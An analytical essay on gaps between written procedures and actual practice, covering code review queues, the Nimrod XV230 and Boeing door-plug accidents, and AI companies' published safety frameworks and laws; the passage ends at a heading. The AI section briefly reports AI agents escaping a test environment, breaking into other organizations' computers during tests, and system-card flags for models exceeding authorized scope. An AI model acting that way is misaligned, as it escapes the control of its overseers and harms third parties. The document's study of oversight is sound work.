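A procedure in a manual depends on someone remembering it. Many software teams instead use a release tool that can block a change until a second engineer approves it. At the software company, such a tool would nearly guarantee that practice matched the rule on timing, because a review could be late only after an emergency override, and the company could count the overrides.

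The tool can record an approval but not whether anyone read the code. Engineers could end up approving one another's changes in seconds, in which case the tool would have the same effect as enforcing the safety cards did on the Australian building site.

Engineers are more likely to do this if proper review holds up their work, and the delay can grow much faster than the workload. By a standard formula from queueing theory, if changes arrive at random and reviews vary a good deal in length, then

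average time to approval = average length of a review / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

With reviews that take 40 minutes on average, a single reviewer would produce the following delays.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to approval, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 90% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 95% | 13 hours 20 minutes |

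When the share of time a reviewer is busy rises from 80% to 95%, the average delay quadruples. A team could therefore follow its rule for months and abandon it just before a product launch, even though nobody's opinion of the rule has changed. The remedy may be fairly cheap. If the company adds a second reviewer and divides the changes between the two at random, each is busy 47.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the average delay falls to about 76 minutes.

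The company can check whether delay is the cause by comparing its release log with the reviewer's workload. If late reviews cluster in the busiest weeks, it probably needs more reviewers. If they are just as common in quiet weeks, another reviewer is unlikely to help much, and the engineers may think the reviews are pointless. In Greece, managers at the firms with symbolic systems complained that ISO 14001 increased red tape and delayed production. Those complaints fit the argument, but people who have decided not to use a system also have a reason to exaggerate the problems it causes.

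### Whether paper systems become real

A gap between procedure and practice may close years after an organization adopts a procedure for show. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new way of allocating its budget. Officials who disagreed with the reform on ideological grounds kept it separate from their actual decisions. But maintaining the appearance of reform required people with the right training, and those people tended to believe in the reform. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to use the new procedure to set its budget.

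Edelman's equal-opportunity officers changed their employers in much the same way. Time alone would not have been enough in either case. The review forms could remain a formality for decades if the software company gives them to a junior administrator with no say over releases.

Leaders can also close the gap suddenly by enforcing the official policy. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American urban elementary school where teachers had worked with considerable autonomy, regardless of the official policy on accountability. A new principal then began to enforce that policy in classrooms. Hallett calls this recoupling, in which a formal ideal and daily practice become tightly linked after a period apart. The teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost their established ways of working and were no longer sure what others expected of them, and many came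 to oppose the principal.

Meyer and Rowan had predicted that attempts to control the work would cause conflict, and the school illustrates this well. It is weaker evidence that recoupling is a mistake, because the teachers' distress does not show whether the pupils learned less, and the old routines may have suited the teachers better than the children. Two years may also be too short to tell a painful transition from lasting damage. Still, enforcement can destroy useful practices as well as negligent ones. If the software company suddenly blocked every unreviewed release, it might also disrupt the engineers' habit of trying a change on a few customers first.

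Operational use of a certified system can also decline with age. Todaro and colleagues found that each additional year since a company's first certification was associated with 0.016 points less operational use, or about 0.3 points over 20 years. The 20-year difference is nearly twice that associated with one point of local concern. Strategic use showed no such pattern. Companies were surveyed only once, so the decline may reflect differences between those that certified in the 1990s and those that certified later. If companies that lost interest gave up their certificates, the remaining old systems should have been the better ones, which would make the decline more surprising.

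### The missing experiment

None of these studies assigned the conditions at random, so in each case better organizations may have had both the favourable condition and the better practice. The easiest condition to test would be who writes the procedure, since a large software company has many teams doing similar work.

The company could let half its teams write their own review rules and give each of the other teams a rule written by a similar team. Each pair of teams would then have identical rules, so if the teams that wrote their rules followed them more closely, the reason could not be that their rules were laxer. The company could also build the rule into the release tool for a separately chosen half of each group. Researchers would use the log of who opened the code to see when reviews took place, and would measure review quality by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers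 caught.

The experiment need not be very large. If the share of timely reviews varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the company would need about 28 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 15-point effect of authorship. The researchers should continue for several years, because the effect might fade as the people who wrote the procedures leave. A large buyer could test the effect of customer scrutiny similarly by randomly choosing which certified suppliers to visit and telling them in advance that the visits will affect future orders.

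No one has run such experiments yet. The ratings below are for the evidence that each condition causes the difference, not just that the two are correlated.

| Condition | Gap between procedure and practice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers monitor the work and punish lapses | Narrower | Moderate. The Chinese survey and the Greek exporters agree, but customers may pick better suppliers |
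| Customers ask only for a certificate | Probably unchanged | Weak. Greek managers' own accounts |
| The firm expects savings or profit | Unclear | Weak. Iatridis and Kesidou and Todaro and colleagues disagree |
| Managers and local people care about the goal | Slightly narrower | Weak. Managers rated both themselves and their systems |
| Regulators inspect closely | Narrower | Moderate. Eleven years of data on American facilities, without random assignment |
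| Regulators threaten sanctions before the firm commits | Wider | Weak. Threats may only change who commits |
| The law requires public reporting | Unknown, though boards pay more attention | Weak. Försterling and colleagues did not measure results |
| Engineers develop the procedure themselves | Narrower | Weak. Two well-matched divisions |
| The release tool enforces the procedure | Narrower on timing, unknown on quality | Argument only |
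| The procedure delays release | Wider | Argument and managers' complaints |
| Years pass after certification | Either | Weak. Case studies of improvement, one survey suggesting decay |
| A new manager enforces the rules suddenly | Narrower, with conflict | Weak on how general it is. One closely observed school |

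## Whether the gap between paper and practice causes accidents

Closing the gap costs money for extra reviewers, better tools and customer visits, so a company may reasonably ask whether doing so would prevent a disaster. Injury statistics provide little evidence on this, because disasters are too rare. The main evidence comes from official inquiries, each of which reconstructs one accident in detail.

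### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why the authorities had considered the aircraft safe, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

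BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. For many of these it only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished, and the Review concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it left a fairly junior person to manage the project without adequate supervision and did not follow its own safety management plan. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case,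 and very few of them knew it existed.

One of the hazards that BAE Systems left open and unclassified was H73, a fire involving a duct that carried hot air between the engines.

| Date | The hazard on the aircraft and on paper |
|---|---|
| About 1969 | The original manufacturer fits the duct |
| About 1979 | British Aerospace adds a cooling system that uses the hot air |
| About 1989 | British Aerospace fits permanent equipment for refuelling in the air |
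| 2004 | BAE Systems hands over its work with H73 unresolved |
| November 2004 | A hot-air duct ruptures on another Nimrod, XV227 |
| By March 2005 | The ministry's team rates H73 "tolerable" |
| September 2006 | Fuel reaches the hot duct on XV230 and ignites |

The fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay beside a fuel tank. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire suppression system. The leader of the ministry's team told the inquest that an explosion there had been graded "improbable", according to Army Technology. This may explain the "tolerable" rating, since such ratings usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood. A fire that would destroy the aircraft can count as tolerable if assessors consider it very unlikely.

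Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's description of a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety". This was policy-practice decoupling, but it occurred among the people whose job was to write and check the safety case, so the safety case could be wrong without anyone at Kinloss breaking a rule.

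Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but he recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the services write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The last recommendation resembles Sandholtz's argument for homegrown standards.

### Boeing's missing record

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The review panel delivered its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2024. By then Boeing had a documented safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks before they cause accidents.

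The panel read 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 employees at six sites, according to FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. The panel found people at all levels who were unaware of the company's safety metrics, and many employees who doubted that the new system would last. Koenig (2024) reports that the panel also described a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and procedures that changed so often they confused employees.

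Boeing employs some of the people who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) notes that Boeing had reorganized the management of these employees to protect their independence, but that managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and furlough rankings. These findings are better evidence of what staff knew and feared than of how often they departed from a procedure, since an employee can doubt a safety system and still follow it.

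An accident investigation gives more direct evidence about practice. On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Someone there had opened the plug without making the required removal record, which is meant to ensure that removed bolts go back in. The next shift and the inspectors also rely on that record to know that there is something to check. Without it, they had no sign in the paperwork that anyone had touched the plug.

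NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* describes "repetitive and systemic" problems with how Boeing removed parts, which suggests that the missing record was more than an ordinary mistake. It also says the FAA had not made sure the company fixed these problems. In the two years before the accident, Boeing's safety management system did not proactively identify and reduce risks. The system was voluntary, and the FAA did not formally oversee it.

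In the title of its announcement, the NTSB blames inadequate training, guidance and oversight. This points more to workers not knowing how to apply the rule than to Boeing having adopted it for show. But Good Morning America reported that investigators could not identify who had left out the bolts, so those workers' reasons remain unknown.

### Whether following the procedure would have prevented the accident

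The claim that the gap caused the accident is strongest for the door plug. A removal record would have prompted someone to check the bolts, and the NTSB said that even one properly installed bolt could have kept the plug in place. An inspector might still have failed to notice that all four bolts were missing, but that seems unlikely.

The Nimrod Review says flatly that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That is plausible, but it would have taken four steps. BAE Systems would have had to recognize the danger, the ministry to accept the finding and then fund a remedy, and engineers to finish the work before September 2006. If each step had an 85% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 52% of the time. The odds would have been better if the ministry had stopped refuelling the aircraft in the air, because that needed no redesign.

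BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE had some grounds for saying this, since the presence of enemy forces cut short the investigation of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's board of inquiry could name only the most probable causes, and the coroner and Haddon-Cave disagreed about where the fuel came from. But this uncertainty does little to excuse the safety case, because each of the three possible sources Haddon-Cave considered would have brought fuel to the same hot duct.

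The safety case also did not create the Nimrod's hazard, which dated from the fitting of the duct in about 1969. The people responsible for the safety case wasted a chance to remove that hazard. The gap between paper and practice therefore caused the Nimrod accident in a weaker sense than it caused the door plug accident, where the unrecorded job was also the one that left the plug without its bolts.

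### Whether the document gave false assurance

A bad safety document might be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. This can happen when an activity would produce much the same verdict whether or not the system was safe.

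Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials are 90% confident that an aircraft has no serious hidden hazard.

| Safety case | Chance of passing a sound aircraft | Chance of passing a dangerous one | Justified confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 98% | 20% | 98% |
| Written on the assumption that the aircraft is safe | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The careless safety case gives the officials almost no information. If they mistake it for a rigorous one, they will put the risk of a hidden hazard at about 2% when it is almost 10%.

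Something like this probably happened at the ministry. According to Human Factors 101, when a duct ruptured on XV227 in November 2004, officials did not consider what it meant for the rest of the fleet. Anyone who believed that BAE Systems had dealt with H73 had less reason to connect it to the rupture than someone who knew it was unresolved.

This explanation has limits, because the safety case cannot have reassured the crews at Kinloss who had never heard of it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" also seems to have come before the document and shaped it. Many officials would probably have been almost as confident without the safety case, which cost the ministry £400,000. To show that the document made matters worse, one would have to find a check that somebody would have made without it.

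Boeing's general safety management system is unlikely to have reassured the employees who doubted it. The false assurance came from the missing record, because people who rely on records normally assume nothing happened when they find no record.

An audit can add to false assurance if it looks only at the document. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. He quotes a witness at the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry who said that audits "tended to chase paper trails". In *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied the corrective actions that followed safety audits and similarly found that the actions mostly fixed paperwork and seldom dealt with serious hazards.

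Whether correcting paperwork improves safety depends on whether anyone uses the document to decide what to do next. At Renton, making sure that workers created removal records would have been the right correction. But if an auditor had made BAE Systems fill in the missing classifications, the safety case would have looked better and the duct would have been just as dangerous.

### Whether one pressure produced both

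A third possibility is that the poor document and the accident had a common cause. The Ministry of Defence began a strategic review in 1998 that led to years of cuts and reorganization. Its logistics organization had to cut costs by 20% in five years, and Human Factors 101 reports that it had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. A 1998 report had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and the growing demands of keeping an old aircraft flying.

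Chapter 13 of the Review links the ministry's inattention to the poor safety case and the failure to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse the history of duct failures. If overstretched managers were neglecting all three, a better safety case alone might have achieved less than the Review suggests, because the same managers would have had to act on it.

But the cuts do not explain everything, because the Review blames two outside contractors, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, for careless work of their own. A common source also does not rule out the other explanations. The cuts may have led to a poor safety case, which then let the hazard through, in which case both the cuts and the gap were causes.

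The explanations differ only if pressure causes accidents in some way other than through the gap between paper and practice. In the invented figures below, 1,000 sites face different amounts of pressure, and the gap itself has no effect on accidents.

| | Accidents at sites with a gap | Accidents at sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 16 of 400 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Low pressure | 1 of 100 (1%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
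| All sites | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 8 of 500 (1.6%) |

Overall, sites with a gap have more than twice the accident rate, but closing the gap would prevent nothing. Reducing the pressure would.

At Boeing too, poor records and poor work may have had a common cause. The expert panel noted that many senior engineers had retired during the pandemic and that Boeing had not replaced them. Losing experienced people could easily make both the records and the work worse. But a record would have alerted the inspectors even if an inexperienced worker had made it.

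### Why inquiries so often find a gap

Inquiries start from accidents, but similar gaps exist at sites that never have one. Walgenbach found that staff in at least 57% of the certified German units he studied did not consistently follow their systems. If gaps were that common everywhere and harmless, two randomly chosen accidents would both have happened at sites with a gap about a third of the time (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The Nimrod and door plug accidents are weaker evidence than a random pair would be, because people who write about safety paperwork choose cases in which it failed.

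Accident investigators also search much harder than auditors do. Haddon-Cave's team went through 30 years of the Nimrod's history, while a certification auditor may have a few days. Suppose 60% of all sites have a serious gap, and investigators find 95% of the gaps while auditors find 30%. Investigators would then report gaps at 57% of accident sites and auditors at only 18% of other sites, even though gaps are equally common in both groups.

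Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, adds to the problem. CBS News reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies behind the door plug accident "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA. In hindsight, H73 likewise looks like the obvious danger in the Nimrod's safety case, but before the fire it was one of many open hazards, most of which never destroyed an aircraft.

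Some of the criticism holds despite this objection because it does not depend on the outcome. Signing off a safety case without reading the reports, while 40% of its hazards were still open, would have been wrong even if no Nimrod had crashed. Hindsight about the door plug also had little influence on the expert panel's findings about Boeing, since the panel can hardly have done most of its 250 interviews in the seven weeks after the accident. However, the panel did know about the earlier crashes, which had prompted its work.

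An inquiry's purpose also matters. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* (2025) points out that Haddon-Cave's review blamed named people and organizations, which civil air accident investigations do not do. He criticized ten individuals. An inquiry that assigns blame may uncover misconduct that a more tactful one would leave alone, but it may also give too much weight to failures it can attribute to someone.

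### What a comparison with accident-free sites would need

For factory work like the door plug job, the comparison could be fairly simple. Researchers would take a large sample of jobs in which workers removed a part, sort them by whether a proper record existed, and count how often hardware was missing or loose afterwards. Unrecorded jobs would be difficult to find, but researchers could look for them in photographs, messages between shifts and orders for replacement parts, or inspect a random sample of finished aircraft for signs of undocumented work.

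Disasters like the loss of XV230 are too rare to study by following operations until one has an accident, so researchers would have to start with the accidents and work backwards. For each accident, they could choose four operations that had none, matched on the equipment's type, age and intensity of use. Assessors would receive the safety documents, maintenance records and staff interviews that existed before the accident. They would spend the same time on each operation, without knowing which ones later had an accident.

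Suppose the assessors found serious gaps in 80% of 50 accidents and at 60% of 200 comparison sites. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Readers could then interpret an inquiry's finding that a gap existed, because they would know how often the same search finds one where nothing went wrong.

The researchers would also need to record staffing, budgets and deadlines at every site. If sites with gaps had more accidents than equally pressured sites without them, pressure alone would not explain the difference. To test for false assurance, they would need to add similar sites with no safety case and check whether a bad one is worse than none. Such sites are very rare where the law requires a safety case. Researchers could instead give experienced engineers the same description of an aircraft, with or without a reassuring safety case,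 and compare how many in each group ask about the duct.

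## Whether AI companies keep their published safety commitments

Very few of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed, whereas the leading AI companies publish their safety documents, so outsiders can compare at least some of the promises with what the companies later do. Decoupling occurs when a company leaves a rule in place and ignores it, but not when it openly rewrites the rule before departing from it, because customers and regulators can then see the change and respond. Critics of AI companies often treat the two as the same offence.

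### What the companies have put in writing

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published a framework in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, models in a position to sabotage important work, and models that could automate research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every developer should do. On known weapons, it says it will keep its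 present protections or stronger ones, including filters on dangerous requests. Anthropic also promises to publish risk reports and aims to have independent experts review them. It describes the public goals in its roadmap for improving safety as "not hard commitments".

OpenAI has two frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, sets danger thresholds, the highest of which is "Critical". The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also covers harmful manipulation but defines no tiers for it.

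Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine AI companies, a recent update extended the framework to cover manipulation, models with unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company. The index also found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

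The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that in all three cases the company writes the rules, can revise them and judges its own compliance. OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

The companies report their test results mainly in system cards. A few also hold certificates, including Anthropic, which announced one for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. OpenAI's new framework mentions that standard as an influence and lists a certificate for ISO 27001, which covers information security. Neither certificate shows that a particular model is safe.

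Many of the promises in the frameworks are modest. Stelling (2025) graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and calculated that a company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 51%, compared with a median of about 18%. These low scores are not evidence of decoupling, since companies can easily keep promises that demand little of them.

### What the law adds

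California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of those risks, according to the news site TensorFeed. If a company loses control of a model and this causes injury or damage, it generally has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

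Because companies still choose their own rules, the law makes ambitious promises risky. A developer that promises outside testing of every model could be penalized for skipping one test, while a competitor that never promised outside testing could not. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal ones, Anthropic by addressing legal requirements in separate documents and OpenAI by using its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. As a result, each company's more ambitious document is probably harder for California to enforce.

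The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. To meet the code, OpenAI has promised to update its report on a model if it has reason to think its earlier risk assessment no longer holds. It will consider an update for its most capable models every six months, but can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a newer model may often arrive before the six months are up, even if customers are still using the old one.

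Neither law does much unless someone checks what companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Verification is so far the less developed part. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and the paper says that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Of these choices, the level of detail matters most for decoupling, because vague rules are hard to break.

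Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. One author now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but they are not impartial judges of how far to trust the companies.

Safety claims can also expose a company to liability under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to comply with its own internal policies. The caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. OpenAI disputes the case and says it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

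Private auditors may soon do some of the checking. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

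### The missing risk tiers

The clearest allegation that an AI company ignored its own published rule concerns OpenAI's new tiers. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost even the smallest company covered by the framework duty at most 0.6% of a year's revenue.

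Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies may choose their rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objects that the framework does not cover loss of control, a danger that drew attention in July when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment.

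OpenAI may have kept to the letter of its Frontier Governance Framework, which does not expressly commit it to publishing a model's risk tier. Under the framework, OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. It could not have assigned a tier for manipulation, because none exists, and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But people who read in May that OpenAI would judge models by tier could reasonably expect to learn each model's tier.

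The missing cyber tier is a small loss, because Astra's Critical rating means much the same thing as the top tier, which describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No published rating can replace the missing loss-of-control tier, but OpenAI does report tests in Astra's system card of whether the model stays within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That reduction is relevant, but Astra's rate could still be unacceptable.

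Readers can't tell from the system card whether OpenAI's staff assigned a loss-of-control tier and kept it private or never assigned one. Keeping it private would be at most a failure to disclose, while never assigning one would be policy-practice decoupling, because staff would have skipped a step that the framework describes.

Other allegations concern missing safeguards or documents. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* describes a similar claim that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by failing to publish a transparency report. Before SB 53, companies with such lapses broke at most a voluntary promise. In 2025, for example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model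 card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

A company can also avoid a rule by not declaring that a model has reached the threshold that triggers it. After the July escape, experts asked whether the model involved had already met the Critical standard, and OpenAI did not answer, according to Fortune (2026). In August the company disclosed that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities*, 2026). It also halted some internal work involving the model, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). The halt is some evidence that the framework can interrupt work, although the bad publicity in July might have led to the same caution without it.

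### The rule that Anthropic rewrote

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would normally deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after installing the required safeguards and checking that the model did not need stronger ones.

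Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. The strongest measures are now industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses while the others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe and each of three rivals adds 3, for a total of 10. A pause removes the careful developer's point. But if that developer's research had been lowering each rival's risk by half a point, the pause would raise the total to 10.5. If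 the research had been lowering it by only 0.2, the total would fall to 9.6. In general, a pause backfires when

number of rivals × risk reduction lost per rival > the careful developer's own risk

The argument is coherent, but Anthropic does not estimate either side of this inequality and has a commercial interest in the answer. The example also leaves out possible benefits of a pause, such as persuading a government or a rival to act.

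The change was not decoupling, whatever its merits, because Anthropic announced it and gave reasons. Anthropic also posts each version of the policy with a marked-up comparison.

Critics reply that a rule that a company rewrites whenever it becomes expensive is also ceremonial. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that frontier development depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company founded to pursue safety comes under pressure to maximize profit. A company can abandon its commitments in this way without breaking a rule, so someone looking for decoupling would miss the change.

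Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and others race ahead, has not yet arisen. If so, it did not drop the promise during a pause that had become too hard to sustain, but it did drop the promise before it was tested. Anthropic had said in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, so careful readers had some notice. Many people still understood the commitment as firm, and a company that benefits from this impression is partly responsible for it.

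Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the 20 months from September 2023 to May 2025, and then five between February and July 2026. A policy for fast-changing technology should change too, but frequent revision is a bad sign if the revisions mostly loosen whatever requirement is about to apply.

### Four weakened pledges

Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. In July 2026, NPR carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio item about companies that had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The study was an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then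 graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator.

The index found that four of the nine companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
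| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |

Weakening a pledge seems to have had little effect on these companies' overall grades. Only OpenAI's grade fell, while Meta's rose and Anthropic still ranked first. The grades also cover many other things, so a company could offset a weaker pledge with better work in other areas. Even so, Meyer and Rowan expected an organization that openly admitted the limits of its formal structure to lose legitimacy, and Anthropic's grade did not fall.

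Anthropic announced its change in a public post, so "quietly" is also the wrong word for what it did. The index counts pledges that became weaker, which is evidence that companies rewrote their rules, not that they broke them. It could hardly measure decoupling, because the institute says that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they are truthful. Two of the 37 indicators also favour the institute's own projects, since companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organized.

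The reviewers found no procedure in xAI's framework that connected a breached danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A company with such a framework could release a very dangerous model without breaking its own rules, so it would not be enough to study only broken promises.

### What outsiders can establish from public documents

Critics and companies could settle part of their dispute by keeping a list of the occasions when a published rule required a company to give something up. For each occasion, an outsider would record which version of the rule was in force and whether the company complied, broke the rule or changed it first. The claim that companies discard rules that become inconvenient would look exaggerated if they had complied on 15 of 20 occasions, and right if they had changed the rule first on 15, even if they had never broken one.

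Dates matter when checking these commitments because a company can follow a new rule before publishing it. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them. If it dropped a test on June 1, released a model without that test on June 10 and published the change on June 30, it would have kept its promise to publish changes on time. But customers who read the framework on June 10 would have misunderstood how OpenAI tested the model.

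Outsiders can establish fairly well whether and when a company published a report and whether it contains what the company promised, but they can seldom tell whether it influenced a decision. Suppose two companies each publish a system card on the day they release a model. One delayed the release by three weeks because its testers found a problem, and the other fixed the date in advance and told its testers to finish the card by then. Both cards could contain the same tests and results. To tell the companies apart, an outsider would have to know when the executives chose the date, what the testers had told them by then and whether a bad result could still have changed the date.

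## Whether daily work inside AI companies follows their documents

Outsiders learned more about daily work at AI companies in 2026 than in earlier years, partly because AI models broke into other organizations' computers during tests and the companies had to explain how. Outside evaluators also reviewed some of the companies' safety claims and occasionally saw unpublished evidence.

### Tests with an open internet connection

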